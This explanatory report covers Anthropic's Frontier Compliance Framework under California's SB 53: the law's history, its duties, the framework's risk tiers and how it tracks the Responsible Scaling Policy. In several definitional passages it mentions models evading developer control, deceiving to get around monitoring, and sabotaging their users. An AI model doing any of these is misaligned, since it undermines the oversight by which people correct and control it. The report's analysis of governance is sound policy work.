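# Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework under California's SB 53

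## What does SB 53 require, and how did Anthropic come to write a framework for it?

The Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) is a document in which Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, describes how it assesses and manages the risk that its most capable models will contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published it on 19 December 2025 because a new California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), was about to require the largest AI developers to write and publish such a document. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Anthropic has revised the FCF at least three times, most recently as version 2 on 24 July 2026.

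### Who and what the law covers

A company's obligations under SB 53 depend on how much computing it uses to train its models and on its revenue. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer becomes a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the act's obligations fall on this second group. When Newsom signed the bill, San Francisco Public Press counted five companies covered by it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

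The harms in question are narrower than the phrase "AI safety" might suggest. *Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few specific things in that incident:

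- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk does not count if it comes from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from the model's combination with other software when the model played no material part in the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. The act does not cover deepfakes, bias or job losses.

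### Duties and penalties

Every large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish on its website a *frontier AI framework*, which documents its protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The act lists ten topics the framework must cover but leaves the substance to the company. In its September analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach", under which developers explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk but don't have to meet any particular standard.

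A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the changed framework with a justification. The act does not define that term, so the company makes the first judgment about which changes are big enough to announce.

A company must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer below the revenue threshold need only provide a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model,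 can serve as the report.

Some of the reporting goes to the state and stays there. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or their theft or alteration, if death or bodily injury results;
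- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The committee explained that this duty exists because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, when no transparency report exists yet. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt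 from California's public records law.

The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their superiors. The company may not retaliate against them for doing so, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

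A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can seek this penalty, but an employee can sue directly over retaliation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under this part of the act but no corresponding fine.

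The penalty for breaking one's own framework is probably the most important provision for understanding the FCF. A company that breaks a voluntary policy mainly faces criticism, but if the same commitment is in its SB 53 framework, the state can take it to court. This also gives developers some reason to promise little, since they can be penalized for breaking each specific promise.

### From a veto to a transparency bill

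SB 53 was the second attempt by its author, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. His first, SB 1047, would have gone much further. It would have required safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down, outside audits and a new state board, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He objected that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", and that it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He accepted that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

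Newsom then asked a group of academics to supply the missing analysis. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. When their draft report came out in March 2025, Anthropic welcomed its emphasis on transparency and pointed to a gap in the law. Frontier AI companies did not have to have a safety and security policy, "even one entirely of their choice", describe it publicly or document their tests, so some did not. Anthropic thought governments could fix this in a "light-touch way", which is close to what SB 53 later did.

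The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It recommended public disclosure of safety practices, independent evaluation, incident reporting and wider protection for whistleblowers. One of its precedents was the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. AI developers similarly know more than anyone else about the risks of their products. The report did not endorse any particular bill.

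On 7 July, Anthropic published its own proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). It called for a federal, state or international law that would require the largest developers to publish a "secure development framework" and a system card for each model, and would make it illegal to lie about complying with the framework. Anthropic suggested a threshold on the order of $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. It compared the proposed framework to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy it has had since 2023, and argued that a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing such disclosures as their models grew more powerful.

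Until 9 July, SB 53 was a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and the Senate had passed it 37–0 in that form. That day, two days after Anthropic's proposal, Senator Scott Wiener announced that the bill would also become a transparency law for the largest AI companies. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the working group's recommendations and developers' existing voluntary commitments. The expanded bill overlaps heavily with Anthropic's proposal, but both drew on the same existing company policies, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the proposal led to the expansion.

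The bill was at its strongest in mid-July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described that version, including the committee's own additions, in an analysis for its 16 July hearing. Amendments between 29 August and 5 September then removed a good deal of it.

| Provision | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
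| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable if death or injury results |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Cyberattacks covered | Those a model conducts or assists | Those a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees in certain safety roles |
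| Power to update who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the change in the last row made the bill stricter. The loss of the audits probably mattered most, because only they would have had an outsider check whether a company was following its framework. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* judged that the remaining enforcement was more "trust" than "verify", since discovering a violation would depend almost entirely on someone inside the company speaking up.

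It is hard to establish who asked for which change. Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, and that Anthropic had provided technical assistance. When asked who had made the individual edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

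### Anthropic's endorsement and the opposition

On 8 September, three days after the last amendments, Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic's main argument was that, without a legal duty, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals. It also preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about the earlier bill because precise mandatory tests would soon have gone out of date.

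Anthropic would have preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state ones, but it backed SB 53 because, it said, advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also said that the bill's threshold, which was based on computing power, might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. The amendments had just removed a power to make such updates.

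The bill Anthropic endorsed required fairly little new work from the company, which by its own account already did most of what the bill required. This doesn't refute the competition argument, but it means the new burden fell more heavily on companies with weaker practices. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that transparency alone "is not sufficient for advanced AI". It now wants mandatory independent evaluation and penalties that scale with global revenue, and it opposes any federal override of state laws unless Congress first passes a regime at least as rigorous as the one Anthropic proposes.

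Most industry groups opposed the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the Legislature amended it further. In a joint letter, these last three argued that small companies can also build dangerous models. The working group's report had likewise cautioned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. The three groups also objected to a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations, which the final act does not give. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Google took no public position, and Meta launched a political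 action committee to resist AI regulation.

The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on 12 September and the Senate agreed to the amended text 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In the announcement from the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the working group's three leaders gave the act measured praise, saying it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

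That left large developers three months to put a framework in place. Anthropic released the first version of the FCF thirteen days before the deadline. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic explained that the FCF would be its compliance document for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It repeated its call for a federal standard and argued that, under the new law, companies could no longer quietly abandon such commitments. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail such a plan before the act took effect.

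## What does the framework say?

SB 53 requires Anthropic to describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics (California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). Anthropic's framework is at least 17 pages long, and its wording varies by version.

Anthropic published version 1 in December 2025 and summarized it at the time. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, describes parts of version 1.1, from March 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI developers change their safety frameworks, quotes parts of version 2, from July 2026, including its changelog. The changelog entries after March mention only thresholds and terminology, so the rest of the March text is probably unchanged in version 2.

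| What SB 53 requires the company to describe | What the FCF offers |
|---|---|
| 1. Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | Risk categories and terms from the EU's code of practice (v1.1, v2) |
| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Risk tiers for each category, in section 2.4 (v1.1, v2) |
| 3. Mitigations that follow from the assessments | An approach to mitigations (v1) and a test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable (v1.1) |
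| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | The same test, mainly for models released outside the company (v1.1) |
| 5. Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Expert consultation on risks (v1.1); independent review of security controls (v2) |
| 6. Updates to the framework | A changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update (v2) |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | Regular testing of security controls (v2) |
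| 8. Response to critical safety incidents | An account of incident response (v1); rehearsals (v2) |
| 9. Internal governance | Not described in Anthropic's summaries |
| 10. Risks from internal use | The same process for some uses; separate processes "in development" for others (v1.1) |

### The risk categories and their European origin

The FCF has four risk categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These are essentially the four main risks in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The EU AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can use the Code to show that they comply. Anthropic had signed the Code by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

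METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written a sample framework based mainly on the Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes the four risks as follows:

- *Cyber offense*: a model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier or more damaging, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *CBRN*: a model makes it easier to obtain or use these weapons, or increases the harm they can do.
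- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- *Harmful manipulation*: someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers, for example through deception or personalized persuasion.

Anthropic's third category also names sabotage, in which a model works against the people or organization using it.

Anthropic's December announcement listed only the first three categories. The changelog entry for version 1.1 records "nascent risk tiers" for harmful manipulation but also refers to revised tiers in "all four systemic risk categories". Version 1 may therefore have named manipulation as a risk without setting tiers for it. By July 2026, Anthropic's public summary of the FCF included harmful manipulation.

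The overlap in categories is by itself fairly weak evidence of European influence, because most developers' frameworks already covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behavior, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and several added manipulation during 2025. The wording is better evidence, since California's law is about "catastrophic risk" but the changelog uses the European term "systemic risk".

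The definition in version 1.1 draws on both laws. It covers "foreseeable and material risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models of the day. "Foreseeable and material" comes from SB 53, and large-scale harm is part of the European idea of systemic risk. Anthropic's two examples, more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage, are close to California's figures.

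The two definitions aren't quite the same, however. SB 53 counts serious injuries together with deaths, so an accident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would meet the statute's casualty threshold. It wouldn't match Anthropic's example of 50 deaths, although Anthropic describes its examples as not exhaustive. The FCF's definition is broader in other ways. It refers to financial damage in general, while SB 53 counts only property damage, and the part that the Future of Life Institute quotes doesn't require the harm to come from the acts listed in the statute.

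Harmful manipulation is the clearest European addition to the framework, because SB 53 lists no equivalent harm. Anthropic's promises about it might still be enforceable in California, since the act requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes. Anthropic could argue that this duty covers only catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

METR used four labels to show where the parts of its example framework come from. The first marks content that the Code explicitly requires in a framework or that comes from the AI Act itself. The second marks content that falls under the Code's broader requirement to describe how the company assesses and reduces risk. The third marks content from SB 53, and the fourth marks material that doesn't come directly from any of these, such as sample methods and best practices.

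METR first based the example on the Code and on AI companies' existing policies. When it revised the text in November 2025 to include SB 53, it kept the Code as its main source. It added headings, including one for reports on the risks of internal use, which SB 53 emphasizes. METR also cited the first item on California's list, about standards, next to its aim of meeting the Code. A company that follows the Code can presumably cite it as one of the standards in its framework.

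Anthropic also reports that, as of July 2026, it was certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, and was helping the US standards agency NIST develop its AI risk guidance. It lists both among its general practices but doesn't mention them in its summary of the FCF.

### From a test result to a safeguard

A risk tier is a level of capability within one category. Anthropic tests what a model can do and compares the results with the tiers to decide which safeguards the model needs.

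Anthropic's summaries do not define the tiers, and Zhu quotes the changelog but not the definitions. The changelog does identify two of the capabilities involved, automated research and development (Tier 2 of sabotage and loss of control) and the production of novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic has revised both thresholds since the first version.

The framework puts automated research under loss of control. METR's description of that risk includes models that create or improve AI systems on their own. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, people would have fewer chances to notice that something had gone wrong.

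METR's example shows how the process could work for cyber offense. The numbers that follow are METR's and shouldn't be read as Anthropic's thresholds.

1. *Early tests.* The developer runs quick, possibly automated tests while it is building the model. It does this each time effective compute doubles (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods), after each later stage of training, and before giving the model new tools or letting more teams use it.
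2. *Full assessment.* Before release, the developer assesses the model thoroughly. It has to make a serious attempt to bring out the model's abilities, because a weak test could put the model in too low a tier.
3. *Tier.* In the August 2025 version, a model reaches the cyber tier if it can carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than it would cost to employ human experts. METR made this measurable by asking whether the model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.
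4. *Safeguards.* The developer needs security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights, and it needs this before it develops a model at that tier. Before release, it must also arrange to check the identity of customers who want to use the model's advanced cyber abilities.
5. *Decision.* The developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

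The order matters in the fourth step because a company that waited until release to improve its security could already have had its model weights stolen. METR warned that the safeguards in its example might be too weak for the tiers they accompany. The Code does not prescribe those safeguards or tiers.

The framework's cyber tiers had become relevant in practice by 2026. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

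Version 1.1 of the FCF has a similar test for the final decision. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the harm's size, likelihood and consequences. Anthropic judges this by reviewing the tiers in each category, which include safety margins. The Code requires such margins because assessments are uncertain and safeguards can fail.

The Code also calls for "clear and measurable thresholds". The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. The institute graded the FCF together with the Responsible Scaling Policy, so its recommendation is only indirect evidence about the FCF's tiers. But the recommendation suggests that the tiers leave more to Anthropic's judgment than METR's eight-hour test would.

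All this works only for risks that someone has already identified. Under version 1.1, Anthropic looks for risks by reviewing research, consulting experts, doing its own safety research, monitoring released models and investigating incidents. It also uses threat modeling, which means working out how a model could cause harm. The Future of Life Institute found no specific procedure for discovering new kinds of risk in a model before its release. Monitoring and incident investigations can help, but what they reveal about a released model comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

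### Models used inside the company

Version 1.1 seems weakest on internal use when compared with the statute. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The framework must also describe how the company manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

Version 1.1 applies mainly to models that Anthropic releases. Some internal uses may go through the same process, while others fall under separate processes that Anthropic was still developing in March 2026, two months after the law took effect. The changelog entries for June and July don't mention any change to this.

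It is debatable whether this satisfies the act. The act requires Anthropic to describe its approach, and an unfinished process is arguably an approach. But a reader can't tell from the description what Anthropic must do before its staff start using a powerful new model. California officials may know more than the public, since they receive the confidential summaries of internal-use assessments.

### Security, outside reviewers and incidents

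Section 3 of version 2 covers security testing. In the passage Zhu quotes, Anthropic says that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. It lists penetration testing, in which testers try to break into its systems, and programs for reporting vulnerabilities. It also lists "third party risk assessments" and tabletop exercises, in which staff rehearse their response to an incident.

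The passage does not specify how often these tests happen, who the independent reviewers are or whether anyone outside Anthropic will see the results. An earlier version of the Responsible Scaling Policy was more specific about such reviews, which Anthropic expected to include checks on a sample of its controls and broad tests by well-known outside experts.

Anthropic gives more detail about its current practice on its website. Anthropic says there that access to the environments where it keeps its models requires two-party controls, approval for each user and multifactor authentication. SB 53's ban on misleading statements may cover these statements, but the law's duty to comply applies only to what is in the framework.

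The statute's requirement on third parties concerns outside assessment of catastrophic risks and of the measures against them. The independent reviews in section 3 only partly address it, because they cover the security around a model, which is one such measure, but don't establish whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The phrase "third party risk assessments" doesn't clearly refer to outside assessment of catastrophic risks either, because in corporate security it usually means checking the risks posed by suppliers. Anthropic does have outside organizations test its models, including METR and government institutes in the US and UK. But its website says it "may" do this across its risk assessments, which is a weaker basis for accountability than a commitment in the FCF would be.

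Version 1.1 refers to both "serious incidents", the European term, and "critical safety incidents", the Californian one, so Anthropic is using one document to deal with two reporting systems. Anthropic draws on its investigations of both kinds of incident when it looks for new risks.

Anthropic's summaries are least informative about governance. The oversight arrangements described on its website mostly concern the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, receive regular risk reports, and employees can anonymously report suspected violations of that policy. The website doesn't explain who at Anthropic is responsible for compliance with the Frontier Compliance Framework.

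### Updates

In section 7.1 of version 2, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. Zhu points out that this follows SB 53 almost word for word, except that the law requires a justification but no changelog.

The extra step probably stems from the EU's Code, which requires a company to assess its framework at least every twelve months and attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed. The company must send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Anthropic therefore needed a changelog anyway, but publishing it was voluntary.

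So far the justifications have been short. Anthropic said it revised the tiers in all four categories in version 1.1 to align them better with its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". Anthropic doesn't explain in the entry what had changed in those assessments, or whether a model now has to be more or less capable to reach a given tier.

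## How does it relate to the Responsible Scaling Policy?

Anthropic uses the FCF to comply with SB 53 and other regulation. It keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a voluntary statement of what it thinks good practice should be. When Anthropic announced these separate roles in December 2025, it said the RSP might go beyond the law or differ from it.

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes the same division. It states that the RSP "may serve some regulatory requirements" and that Anthropic will deal with the rest in separate documents. It also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. An accident that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under SB 53 but fall well short of that scale.

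The legally required FCF covers some risks that the voluntary RSP does not. According to Anthropic's July 2026 summary, the RSP's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development (R&D). The FCF also covers cyber offense, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organization GovAI, points out that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the RSP in February 2026 and gave no explanation in the new text.

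The RSP requires more public disclosure about models that Anthropic uses internally. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated R&D than any model it has publicly analyzed. SB 53 requires only confidential summaries on internal use, and Anthropic's processes for it were still partly unfinished in version 1.1 of the FCF.

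### Which document the law applies to

SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its published frontier AI framework, and the law's 30-day rule on material modifications applies to the same document, which for Anthropic is the FCF. If Anthropic failed to publish an analysis that only the RSP requires, it would face criticism and perhaps questions from its board, but no fine for breaking its framework.

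Under Anthropic's own rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the RSP, propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, a tighter deadline than the statute's 30 days.

The RSP probably doesn't also count as a frontier AI framework, though SB 53 can be read either way. Anthropic has named a different document as its framework, and the RSP has neither the statute's definition of catastrophic risk nor a threshold for cyberattacks. However, SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, and the RSP contains the same kind of protocols. Even if the RSP isn't a framework, the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could plausibly cover statements Anthropic makes under the RSP, because the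 ban isn't limited to the framework.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote the RSP two months after the first FCF. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it had publicly promised to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe only if its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Certain capability levels required specific safeguards. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

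Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed these unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone, now include security that could stop a state from stealing model weights.

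The company also added two kinds of publication. *Risk Reports*, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from its models and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists safety goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and it has since revised some of them. Anthropic writes in the roadmap's change log that early discussions left it skeptical that isolated networks, one of its security ideas, would be feasible within one to two years.

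Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund report a second reason: the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

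The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), replied that little in the new policy would bind the company. In some situations, Anthropic promises to make a "strong argument" that its models are safe, but it also judges whether the argument is strong enough, and it can rewrite the policy at any time. Mowshowitz concluded that the policy depends on trust. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors all have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched. Mowshowitz pointed out that it makes no such promise for the situation he considers most likely, in which a strong competitor has worse safety measures and Anthropic has no significant lead.

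He is right about the gap. Anthropic's promise there is procedural. The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already impose. Williams and Freund were less troubled by the loss of the pause commitment, since an escape clause had already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They thought it better to drop a promise openly than to keep one the company wouldn't follow. Their defense of the rewrite is reasonable, but it implies that the earlier commitment was weaker than many readers had believed.

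Mowshowitz also asked whether Anthropic had called its roadmap items "goals" to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act, New York's similar law. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because Anthropic had already named the FCF as its compliance document. Softer wording in the RSP would protect Anthropic legally only if the RSP also counted as a framework.

Version 1.1 of the FCF, released six days after the RSP rewrite, still requires Anthropic to judge whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, mainly for models it releases. On this point, the FCF may now be closer to the old RSP than the new RSP is, although Anthropic makes the judgment itself.

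### The two version histories

The FCF entries below come from the changelog that Zhu reproduces, and the RSP entries come from Anthropic's own changelog. RSP version 2.2 was in force when Anthropic published the first FCF.

| Date | FCF | RSP |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | v1: initial version | |
| 24 February 2026 | | v3.0: complete rewrite |
| 2 March 2026 | v1.1: revised tiers in all four risk categories; first tiers for harmful manipulation | |
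| 2 April 2026 | | v3.1: new definition of the automated R&D threshold; clarifications on internal feedback and on Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 29 April 2026 | | v3.2: more power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside review of Risk Reports |
| 26 May 2026 | | v3.3: revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; changes to reports on individual models |
| 8 June 2026 | v1.2: revised thresholds for automated R&D and for novel chemical and biological weapons; terminology matched to RSP v3.1 and v3.2 | |
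| 8 July 2026 | | v3.4: automated R&D threshold revised again; four changes to Risk Reports |
| 24 July 2026 | v2: automated R&D threshold revised to match RSP v3.4; minor terminology corrections | |

Anthropic's version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a change. Anthropic revised the tiers in every category for version 1.1, but the only substantive change it lists for version 2 is to one threshold.

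From June onward, changes to the FCF's thresholds follow changes to the RSP. Anthropic revised the RSP's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May and the FCF's 13 days later, explaining both changes with the phrase "to better track the threat model of concern". The FCF's June revision of the automated R&D threshold probably carried over a change made to the RSP 67 days earlier, in April. The connection is less clear for version 1.1, which followed the RSP rewrite by less than a week, because Anthropic doesn't mention the RSP in that version's entry.

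Most of the changes that carried over were to thresholds and terminology. The FCF changelog has no counterpart to the Trust's new powers or to the July changes to Risk Reports, so as far as the changelog shows, those remain voluntary.

### The automated R&D threshold

The automated R&D threshold best shows how a change passes from one document to the other, because Anthropic revised it three times in five months. It is meant to mark the point where AI systems could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers.

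RSP version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the lower threshold, but that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the need to rule out the lower threshold by replacing both with a single high one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

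Some readers took the new wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, and it gave two ways to reach the threshold:

1. Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
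2. AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because of automated AI research. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubled rate of progress, and it must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their training methods in a year, which gives a ninefold gain. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate would mean making that gain in one year.

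Version 3.4 kept the first route and changed the second. The changelog lists no change to this threshold in versions 3.2 or 3.3, so the April wording presumably remained in effect until July.

| Part of the second route | RSP v3.1, April 2026 | RSP v3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What progress must be double | "the rate we'd expect in the absence of significant AI contributions" | "both the rate we'd expect and the fastest rate of extended progress" seen without such contributions |
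| What happens if the trend continues | It "could lead to even greater acceleration" | It "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

"Extended" means over at least three generations of models. For example, suppose AI progress had never exceeded 10 units a year before AI contributed much to research, and without AI it would now have slowed to 5, perhaps because chips had become scarce. If AI tools brought it back up to 10, progress would be double the rate expected without AI, and a model could meet the April test, but the July test would require progress to reach 20.

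This is essentially Anthropic's reason for the change. It argues that if overall progress is steady or slowing, AI may only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes, and the trend could well continue without speeding up. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace, but admits that this has been hard to define.

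The argument makes sense for a threshold about speed. It is less convincing for the FCF, where Anthropic treats automated R&D as a loss-of-control risk, because AI systems could also do much of the research while progress stays steady. The first route covers that situation only once models could replace the entire research staff. Both wording changes make the second route harder to satisfy.

### When the legal text follows the voluntary one

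Anthropic changed the FCF's threshold on 24 July, 16 days after it changed the RSP's. Its stated reason, according to the changelog in Zhu, was "to align with updates to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (v3.4)". The entry doesn't include the new threshold, but "align" suggests the two definitions are now close.

Copying thresholds from the RSP into the FCF makes practical sense, because Anthropic has to test the same models under both policies and two different definitions of automated R&D would cause confusion. It also gives those thresholds legal force that they don't have in the RSP, which is a benefit of the law when Anthropic makes a threshold stricter.

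But Anthropic can use the same process just as easily to loosen a threshold. SB 53 holds the company only to its current framework, which it may change as long as it justifies material modifications. In July, Anthropic made the substantive decision through the RSP's voluntary process, and the legal standard followed about two weeks later. Anthropic had argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. The law did little to make this change difficult, though Anthropic did announce it in both changelogs.

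The FCF changelog also contains little justification of its own. Its stated reason for changing the threshold is that the RSP changed, so readers have to open the RSP to learn why. The explanation there is fairly detailed. It is unclear whether a cross-reference to a voluntary policy is enough justification under SB 53, or whether changing one threshold is a "material modification".

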